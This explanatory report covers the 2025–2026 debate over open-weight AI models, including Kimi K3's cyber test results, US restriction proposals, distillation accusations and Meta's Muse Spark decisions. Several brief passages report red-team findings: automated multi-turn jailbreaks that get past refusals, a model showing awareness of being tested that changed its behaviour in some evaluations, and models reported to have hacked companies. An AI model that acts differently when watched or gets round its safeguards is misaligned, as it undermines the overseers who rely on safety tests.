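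### Who should pay

Open models benefit many but earn little revenue, so each potential funder has a reason to let others pay. A company that gains from cheap AI may still pay, as Meta did, but Lambert doubted that such funding could continue as costs rose from hundreds of millions of dollars toward a trillion. He thought the most likely way to fund a new Ai2 was "befriending a billionaire". Another option was for a group of large companies to give a few million dollars each, which he expected to take years to organise. Ball suggested sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds. He also feared that a global consortium, which the researcher Yann LeCun considers inevitable, would be bad for the world.

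Neither man presented federal funding as a full solution. Lambert said he did not know whether a crash program modeled on the Manhattan Project could work, and that he would not advocate one.

He was also sceptical of Reflection's approach, which he understood to be releasing one excellent model and charging customers to run it on their own premises. A closed developer could offer the same service if it protected its weights well enough. He expected more from developers who release many models and learn from the people using them, as Qwen did.

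Nvidia has a clearer motive. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, explains that if a few closed developers come to dominate AI, they can design their own chips and stop buying Nvidia's. Open models help Nvidia keep a larger number of customers. But Lambert also describes the spending as a personal bet by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and warns that it would probably end without him. Much American work on open models would then lose its main supporter. This includes Ai2's NSF project, which gets half its money from Nvidia.

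### When not to release

Neither of the two founding essays sets a capability level above which a developer should withhold its weights. In July 2025 Lambert wrote that the world needed new systems to reduce misuse, but that corporations alone should not control them. He argued that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons and that society should prepare for it to be everywhere. His argument is reasonable where defences can improve, for example when programmers use the same models to find and fix software flaws. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a defence may take years to develop.

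Supporters of open models later gave more attention to safety. In *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, Lambert (2026) recommends an essay by the American company Thinking Machines Lab on releasing powerful weights safely, and another by Brand. Brand argues that people regularly bypass closed models' safeguards and have already used those models to cause real harm, while the risks of open weights remain hypothetical. This weakens the case for treating closed models as safe, but the developer of a closed model can still correct a failure after release.

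The July proposal limited the risk in another way, by aiming about two years behind the frontier. If people could already download Chinese models of similar ability, the added risk would be small. Lambert dropped this limit in August, when he asked for open models that "should be the best models in the world". He later estimated that running a model with two trillion parameters would take about $100,000 of computing a day, plus expert staff. That cost might keep some attackers away, but it would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group.

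The August essay also proposes giving laboratories money and chips with "the directive to release the models openly". A laboratory that accepted those terms could find it hard to withhold a model that turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI had no such obligation in July 2025, when it postponed gpt-oss to run more safety tests.

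## Kimi K3 and the dispute over restricting open weights, July 2026

In the summer of 2026, two Chinese companies each published what was then the most capable open-weight model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and published its weights on July 27. K3 came so close to the best American models that the Trump administration reportedly discussed restricting Chinese open models. More than 200 companies signed a letter opposing restrictions.

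### From GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

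K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but said K3 consistently beat the other models the company tested, according to Constellation Research's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3*. The independent tester Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 third on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge.

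Taboga compares K3's prices per million tokens with those of its competitors. The table's fourth column shows what it cost to run every test in the index.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of the whole index | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
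| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

R1 had cost a small fraction of what o1 did. K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as the typical model to finish the same tests. Running the whole index on K3 therefore cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3 was the slowest model in the comparison.

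K3's weights are harder to use than R1's. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that they take up 1.56 terabytes, so holding them requires at least 20 chips of 80 gigabytes each, compared with nine for R1. K3's licence also restricts commercial hosting by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, while anyone may sell access to R1. The size and the licence both make it harder for other hosts to undercut Moonshot. Moonshot itself had too few machines, and within days of the launch it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers.

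### The joint test of K3's cyber capabilities

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the results of a joint test of K3 on July 23, four days before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main exercises.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is given a flaw and must build a working attack from it, with credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 never reached that stage, while the most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

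The other exercise, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven of ten.

The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A year earlier, even the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had retrained for hacking could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The simulations differ, so this is a loose comparison, but the change is large. The Last Ones is easier than a real attack because nobody defends the network and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

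K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. To measure what the American models could do, the institutes had to switch off safeguards that ordinary customers cannot. An attacker would therefore have to weigh K3's lower ability against the refusals and monitoring of a stronger closed model, so the difference in danger between them is smaller than their scores suggest.

The results were preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. K3's marginal risk looks modest compared with GLM-5.2, since it scored eight points higher on one test and completed six more steps on the other. But GLM-5.2 had raised that baseline only the month before. Wallace and colleagues warned about this gradual accumulation of risk when OpenAI released gpt-oss.

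### What US officials considered

Much of the talk of a ban came from anonymous sources. On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials had considered four measures in 2025:

- The Commerce Department would put several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, effectively cutting off American access to their models without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office would publish a warning about Chinese laboratories.
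- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department would use its powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all four, according to Axios, but some of them had since left and K3 had revived the effort. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios. Reuters gave a different account of the Entity List, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Reuters said an interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, and the administration was holding the decision back.

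Accounts of President Trump's position also conflict. DW reported that he was threatening to block American access to Chinese models. When reporters asked him on July 27 whether China was stealing American technology, he replied that the United States was "leading China substantially in AI" and announced no ban, according to Telangana Today's *US ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026).

Officials said publicly that they were considering sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business on July 21 that the administration supported open-source models but could sanction foreign companies for stealing from American ones, MeriTalk reported. He said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. He later wrote on X that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

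None of these proposals would have stopped an American company from publishing its own weights. The government had recently interfered with American releases, but those models were closed. In June, export controls forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks after a dispute over a security vulnerability, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

Anthropic had also proposed, about five weeks before K3, that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. David Sacks, who no longer held the title of AI adviser but co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, used K3 to argue against such rules. He wrote that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He was right that American regulators could not stop Moonshot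 from publishing, but that does not make testing American models useless, because they were considerably more dangerous than K3 in the joint test once their safeguards were off.

### What came of the proposals

In early August, the White House finished a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit advanced closed models for government review before release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

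*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-model company on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice. In November officials were discussing a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

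Chip controls may have a larger effect on the supply of open weights. Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months, but it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Slower Chinese releases would give American developers more room to withhold their own weights, even though the US government had not restricted publishing them.

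### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

The case for sanctions depended on an allegation of distillation. On July 22, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026). He distinguished this from ordinary distillation, which he called vital to open innovation.

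In February, Anthropic had made a related accusation that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of them to Moonshot, which it said had concentrated on coding, tool use and the reasoning that agents need. Taboga notes that Moonshot later reported K3's strongest results in the same areas, but calls the claims contested.

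According to Notebookcheck, a Moonshot employee replied to Kratsios that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 on July 16, which left two weeks to copy Fable and train K3. The objection has some force, but Anthropic had first launched Fable on June 9, before export controls took it offline. Distillation can also be done at the end of training, as it was for DeepSeek's small R1 models. Moonshot itself neither confirmed nor denied the charge. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected it and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems.

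Even successful copying has limits. Taboga explains that a student model learns from the steps its teacher took, so it has little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. If it departs from the teacher's path with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps, then over T steps

probability of at least one departure = 1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it will make at least one error in 63% of 100-step tasks. A model trained by reinforcement learning has practised handling the situations its own errors create. Distillation may therefore raise test scores more than it improves performance on long tasks, though Taboga considers the question open.

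In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), the policy analyst Fedasiuk says he thinks ending large-scale copying would slow Chinese laboratories but not stop them, because they also do serious research of their own. He would sanction industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself, since anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data.

The answer also affects how much safety a closed developer gains by withholding weights. If rivals can reproduce much of a closed model from its outputs and publish the result, withholding the weights only delays the spread of the model's abilities. To prevent that spread, the developer would also have to guard access to the model.

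### The open letter

On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft had organised. It eventually had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). They included Amazon, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and the open-model developers Mistral, Reflection and Arcee. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

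The signatories begin with open-source software, which underlies most of the internet and which many American companies built on. They want open weights to play the same role in AI. Their economic argument is that open weights let startups, hospitals and universities use advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for simple tasks. They also argue that open weights increase competition in chips, cloud computing and applications, because many companies can adapt and host the same model. Customers, they say, can keep their data, change the model to suit their needs and avoid depending on one supplier.

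This part of the letter is fairly hard to dispute, since it describes what customers were already doing with open models, and even Anthropic accepted most of it. It supports having good open models in general, but does not show that every model should be open.

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" once they leave the developer's control. But they oppose banning them because attackers already use advanced AI, and defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses. This argument makes sense for a bank that wants to search its own code for flaws without sending it to an outside company.

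They also argue that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety. Closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and if the whole economy relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure. Many researchers can examine an open model and develop safeguards for it. The comparison with open-source software is weaker here, because nobody can find a fault by reading billions of weights the way a programmer can by reading source code. Researchers can test and retrain an open model, but they can't make people with older copies install the improved one.

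The signatories asked the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying. Willison found this defence surprising. OpenAI was a signatory even though its terms forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs.

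The letter does not mention China or K3, although the reported plans concerned Chinese models. It also does not commit any company to publishing weights. OpenAI and Google could sign it and keep their best models closed, so their signatures are evidence about what they wanted from the government but very weak evidence that companies were racing to open their models.

### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on July 27 in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

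He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would address neither of his main worries. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. The most dangerous model of this kind might be one that China trains in secret and never publishes. His other fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. Open weights can increase these risks, he argued, but a ban on use by legitimate American businesses would not stop criminals from downloading the files.

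Amodei proposed three other measures. He wanted the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and prevent smuggling. He also wanted it to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thought could bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones despite a shortage of chips. Finally, he wanted to require safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, while exempting less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities.

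He disagreed with the signatories about safety. He thought broad access was at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders as the reverse. In biology, for example, he thought a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted testing to decide such questions.

Mandatory testing could still keep some weights private, because a dangerous model might pass only if its developer could monitor its users. Amodei did not want to assume that result, and mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that could make open models safer. An American testing law would not have bound Moonshot, which is a larger gap in his proposal. He conceded that testing would have to be global and include China, and thought limited cooperation against biological weapons was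 possible because China also has an interest in preventing them.

### Who stood to gain

Both sides argued for policies that would help their businesses. Forlini (2026), like Lambert, points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that open models help Nvidia sell chips. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines that companies use to run open models. Replit, which builds coding tools on other companies' models, benefits when those models get cheaper. Its president, Michele Catasta, said Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

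OpenAI's interest is less obvious because it competes with the models it was defending. Forlini suggests OpenAI feared the government would decide which models companies may offer. The company had just had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic sells only closed models and was preparing to go public after reaching a valuation of $965 billion in May. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. The source did not name the laboratories or allies, so the claim does not confirm or refute Amodei's denial.

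The measures Amodei supported would also help Anthropic by slowing Chinese rivals and making Claude harder to copy. But mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic's models too, and he rejected the ban, which would have protected the company most directly. Commercial interest alone does not explain why Anthropic refused to sign while Google and OpenAI, which also depend on closed models, signed.

### What the markets made of K3

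Share prices give some evidence of which companies investors thought K3 would hurt. Taboga compared closing prices at the start and end of a short period around each release.

| Share or index | R1, January 24–27, 2025 | K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
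| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |

The overall falls were almost identical, but different companies lost the most. Taboga argues that R1 was bad news for Nvidia because it seemed to show that good models needed fewer chips. K3 was expensive, so it did not suggest this. It showed that one more company could sell a model near the frontier, which was worst for other companies trying to do the same. Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, had made the highest-scoring open model before K3.

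Taboga calls these figures descriptive and does not claim that the releases caused the falls. Both periods were during earnings seasons, and in July chip shares were already falling more broadly and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Other news could have increased or hidden the effect of either release, and Taboga did not try to separate them. The choice of dates was also somewhat arbitrary. Futures tied to Anthropic and OpenAI fell 1.8% and 5.0% after K3, but they trade on cryptocurrency exchanges where low liquidity can distort prices.

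Differences between the Chinese companies fit Taboga's explanation. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi all publish open models, but Alibaba and Tencent lost little and Xiaomi gained 3.9%. All three can earn money from cloud services, phones or large customer bases whichever model is best. Zhipu and MiniMax depend much more on their models. On this view, open releases mainly threaten companies that sell a model of similar quality and little else.

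American laboratories are less exposed because their customers also pay for the reliability, support and tools that protected them after R1, and for a company they can hold to a contract. A strong model is worth little to customers who can't get access to it, as happened when Moonshot paused subscriptions. Despite these advantages, the share of OpenRouter traffic handled by the four leading American laboratories' closed models fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in the week of July 20, although their total usage there nearly tripled because the market grew so fast. K3 had been available for only four days when that July week began, so earlier and cheaper models probably account for most of the lost share.

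The first American responses to K3 were closed models. Within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash. Meta's open release followed in August. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories hold finished models back until a rival catches up, though Taboga found no public evidence for this. If they are right, K3 may have sped up closed releases more than open ones.

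## Meta's closed Muse Spark and its return to open releases, July 2025 to late 2026

Meta had published the weights of its best models more consistently than any other large American company, so its decisions after R1 are the closest available test of whether a developer can withhold a model's weights for safety reasons while rivals publish theirs. In April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in May and June that safety concerns made the model unsuitable for open release. In October Meta published the weights of a later version.

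### Llama 4 and Zuckerberg's warning

In 2024 Zuckerberg predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025, but the Llama 4 models released that April fell well short. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) calls the release "disastrous" and says it led Zuckerberg to rebuild Meta's entire AI organisation. Meta spent $14.3 billion on 49% of Scale AI, mainly to hire Wang and some of his best staff, and offered a few researchers pay packages of more than $1 billion.

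Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) wrote in *Meta Superintelligence* that the "real wake-up call" was Meta losing its lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek. If they are right, R1's first effect on Meta was to increase its spending on building strong models rather than its willingness to release them openly.

At the end of July 2025, Zuckerberg published a letter about superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human abilities. He wrote that its benefits should be shared widely but that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*. A year earlier, he had called open source necessary for a positive AI future. But Fortune (2025) noted that he had also said on a podcast at the time that a significant change in capabilities might make publication unsafe.

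Zuckerberg's letter came about a week after the White House endorsed open models and just before OpenAI published gpt-oss. Meta was becoming more cautious about open weights while OpenAI was returning to them. Zuckerberg did not say which capabilities would lead Meta to withhold a model, so outsiders could not check whether a later decision followed from his warning.

### The tests behind the "high risk" rating

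Meta launched Muse Spark on April 8, 2026 as the model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes a reasoning model that can handle images, use tools and coordinate several agents.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, concluded that without safeguards the model would likely be "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. The table shows some of the scores behind this rating, out of 100. Meta left Claude Opus 4.6 out of this comparison because it refused too many of the questions.

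| Test | Subject | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Practical problems in virology | 49.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| ProtocolQA | Problems with laboratory procedures | 87.3 | 77.5 | 89.9 |
| WMDP-Bio | Knowledge related to biological weapons | 88.4 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge related to chemical weapons | 85.6 | 81.0 | 85.6 |
| SeqQA, with tools | DNA and protein sequences | 97.3 | 96.5 | 93.7 |
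| BioDesign Tools | Use of biological design software | 46.2 | 58.5 | 59.5 |

These tests measure skills that are also useful in ordinary science. Meta ran a second set on "bottlenecks", the obstacles that can prevent someone from making or using a weapon, and compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models. On chemical threats, Muse Spark scored 66.7 and the best open model scored 53.3. On biological threats, Muse Spark scored 50.0 and the best open model scored 56.3. Both scored 92.0 on carrying out an operation.

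Meta based the rating on the whole set of results, not on any single one. It decided it could not rule out that a public release would materially help someone carry out one of the attacks it had considered. This is a cautious standard, since a model can count as high risk without anyone having shown that it would help a real attacker.

Muse Spark was less worrying in cybersecurity. It solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench test on the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower". The evaluation company Apollo Research found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any other model it had examined, which makes all the tests slightly harder to trust. Meta then found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities.

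### Safeguards that depend on Meta hosting the model

Meta released Muse Spark because it judged that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". For chemical and biological threats, it relied on refusals, systems that detect and deter people who keep trying to misuse the model, and long-term monitoring for potential attackers. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) also lists filtered training data, safety training, guardrails built into the product and automated monitoring of live traffic.

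Monitoring, deterrence and product guardrails work only while Meta hosts the model, and fine-tuning can undo much of the safety training. Filtering the training data offers more lasting protection, because a model cannot easily produce information that was not in its training data. But Muse Spark had scored high enough to cause concern despite any filtering Meta had done.

Meta also ran BioTIER, a test of requests that could support biological weapons development, on the hosted product rather than the bare model. Muse Spark refused or answered safely 98.0% of the time. On a broader test of harmful requests, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns got past the model's own refusals 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

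Wang's explanation therefore agrees with Meta's evidence. Publishing the April model unchanged would have removed several of the safeguards that had made Meta willing to release it. Meta's decision to keep the model closed is stronger evidence of restraint than the same decision from a company that has never published its best models. Wang's view also mattered more than a spokesman's because Meta's rules gave him, as chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk the power to approve a release.

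### What Meta's framework says about open releases

Those rules are in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Its second version is dated April 7, 2026, the day before Muse Spark launched. A model is high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of the listed attack scenarios. Meta may then release it only after safeguards have lowered the risk to moderate.

The framework has stricter requirements for open releases than for closed ones. Meta considers attackers who can only send prompts to a closed model, but for open weights it also considers attackers who retrain the model. It commits to training such a model further in specific dangerous areas to estimate how capable it could become, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Meta must also update its safety report if moving a model from a closed to an open release materially alters the risk.

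The framework's numbers are less helpful for open weights because Meta gives no separate figure for a model that someone has retrained to comply. Its example of an acceptable result in biology is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time against every attack in a typical collection.

In the first version of Meta's rules, from February 2025, the measure for a high-risk model was "Do not release". Meta later changed this to "Deploy with mitigations". It also changed the test for high risk, which had mainly been whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. That is harder to meet than substantially contributing to one, so the new version puts more models in the high category but lets Meta release them with safeguards. Muse Spark might not have counted as high-risk under the old test, so the change is weak evidence that Meta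 relaxed its rules in order to launch it.

### Whether rivals' models count

Unlike OpenAI's framework, Meta's has no clause that lets the company reduce safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model without them. Rivals' releases also don't affect which outcomes Meta lists as catastrophic. An outcome qualifies if people could not achieve it with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so helping someone make a weapon stays on the list even if a Chinese open model can already do it. This avoids the problem Wallace and colleagues identified, in which each new open model makes the next one look harmless.

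Meta does use rivals' models in other parts of its assessment. It compares each new model with similar ones and reports the results. It also considers other models' test results and known incidents when it estimates the remaining risk. In an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task, the comparison group may use textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models".

That last choice can make a large difference. Suppose 30% of participants complete a dangerous laboratory task with Meta's model and 5% do so with the internet alone, an uplift of 25 percentage points. If a published rival model raises the comparison group's success rate to 28%, the uplift falls to two points, although Meta's model is no less capable. The framework has no rule for how Meta should decide when the two baselines lead to different conclusions, which leaves its managers considerable discretion.

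In April, one of the unnamed models already matched or beat Muse Spark on two of the three bottleneck tests. Wang still defended withholding Muse Spark's weights in May and June, so for those months at least, Meta did not treat a comparable open model as sufficient reason to publish them.

### The reversal of August 2026

In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and Meta signed the open letter against restricting open weights. On August 10, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta designed Glimmer to run on a laptop and trained it by distillation from Muse Spark.

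Distillation trains a smaller model on a closed model's answers, so a company can share some of the closed model's ability without publishing that model. The company chooses the answers and can leave out hazardous biology. Glimmer's release was therefore compatible with Wang's position on Muse Spark.

Meta made a more significant promise the same day, to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". Nolan describes Muse Spark 1.2 as the company's most advanced model on the market at that time. If Meta had published it immediately, the company's best available model would again have been open, as in 2024.

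Zuckerberg explained the change in the 6,500-word *The Future is for Everyone*. He called balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that a few institutions must control it. He argued that because people disagree about what makes a good life, each person should be able to direct powerful AI toward their own goals. He told Axios that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing (*Zuckerberg*, 2026).

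Nolan reports that he also presented Meta's open models as critical to challenging those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. He opposed restricting access to foreign open models and asked the US government to remove obstacles for American ones, such as their poorer access to training data. He wrote that delaying American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to the country's lead.

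Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, questioned why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable than people. He pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, according to Fortune (2026). His criticism applies to building superintelligence whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

Zuckerberg's argument about power is also incomplete because the free hosted versions Meta planned to offer would already give billions of people access. Publishing the weights would let people use the model without Meta's permission, but that also makes misuse hard to stop. Someone who worries more about concentrated power than about biological attacks may accept this tradeoff, though Meta's April report had treated the biological risk as serious enough to require safeguards that Meta cannot maintain once the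 weights are public.

The essay also proposed a private mode in which Meta could not see what users ask their personal agents. That would protect users but weaken the monitoring on which Muse Spark's release had partly depended. As a new check on releases, Zuckerberg offered to give Meta's independent board the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether models met them, Axios reported.

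### The weights of Muse Spark 1.2

Meta released the weights as Muse Spark Open on October 15, 66 days after promising them. By then it had launched two newer models. It launched Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September without saying whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Muse Wonder followed on October 12, and Meta said it matched ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

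Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are used for each token. The model can take in a million tokens at once. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, and Meta says two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run the model together. Most people would use it through a company that hosts it.

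The published model differs from the closed Muse Spark 1.2. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta staff who work on PyTorch, explains that Meta gave the published model additional safety training to make it more resistant to misuse when it runs without system guardrails. This was a sensible response to the problem in the April report.

Meta said it had evaluated the model for the most severe risks under its "Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that the model met the thresholds for release. It published the weights with detailed results in the model card and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". The earlier framework had promised a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which allows some delay.

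The Muse Model License is more restrictive than Glimmer's licence. It has what Meta calls limited commercial terms, which let "many developers" use the model for free. Like the licence for Kimi K3, it gives Meta some protection against large companies profiting from the model's weights.

Muse Wonder stayed closed. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wanted to keep it proprietary, and that Wang cited security and performance when discussing the company's approach.

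### Why Meta changed course

One explanation is that competition overrode Meta's safety judgment. If so, Meta should have changed its plans after a rival's release, cited rivals as a reason and published without better evidence that the model was safe. The timing fits, since the August promise came 25 days after Moonshot announced K3, and Zuckerberg openly linked open releases to competition with China. But Axios had already reported in April that Meta intended to resume some open releases once its new AI organisation was running. K3 therefore cannot have caused that intention, though it may have affected which model Meta published and when. Meta also took more than two months to release the weights and changed the model in that time, so it did not simply rush out the existing version.

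A second possibility is that Meta found better safeguards. The extra training supports this, as does Meta's statement that the model met the release thresholds. The decisive evidence would be a test showing that Muse Spark Open remains at moderate risk after a skilled attacker has retrained it, but Meta's launch announcement does not describe one. OpenAI, by comparison, described how it had retrained gpt-oss and how the resulting model scored. Better refusals alone would not be enough. According to PyTorch, the open model shares its base model with the closed Muse Spark 1.3, so someone who removed the added safety training would have much of the same underlying ability.

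Safety may have been a convenient reason for a commercial decision. A company with mainly commercial motives would keep its best model closed, open an older one once it had a replacement, and limit how competitors could use it. Meta did all three. It released Muse Spark Open three days after Muse Wonder, much as OpenAI had released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5. Meta's finances had also changed since Zuckerberg said that selling AI was not its business. His August essay describes charging people for extra computing power through an auction. Nolan suggests that Meta may have returned to open weights to regain momentum after its models fell behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to win government support.

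The commercial account has a weakness too, because Meta documented the biological risk in detail and rated its own product as likely high risk, which it would hardly have needed to do just to justify keeping the weights private. A real safety concern and a commercial interest could both have favoured a closed release in April. By October, the commercial cost of opening Muse Spark 1.2 had fallen, whether or not the safety concern had been resolved.

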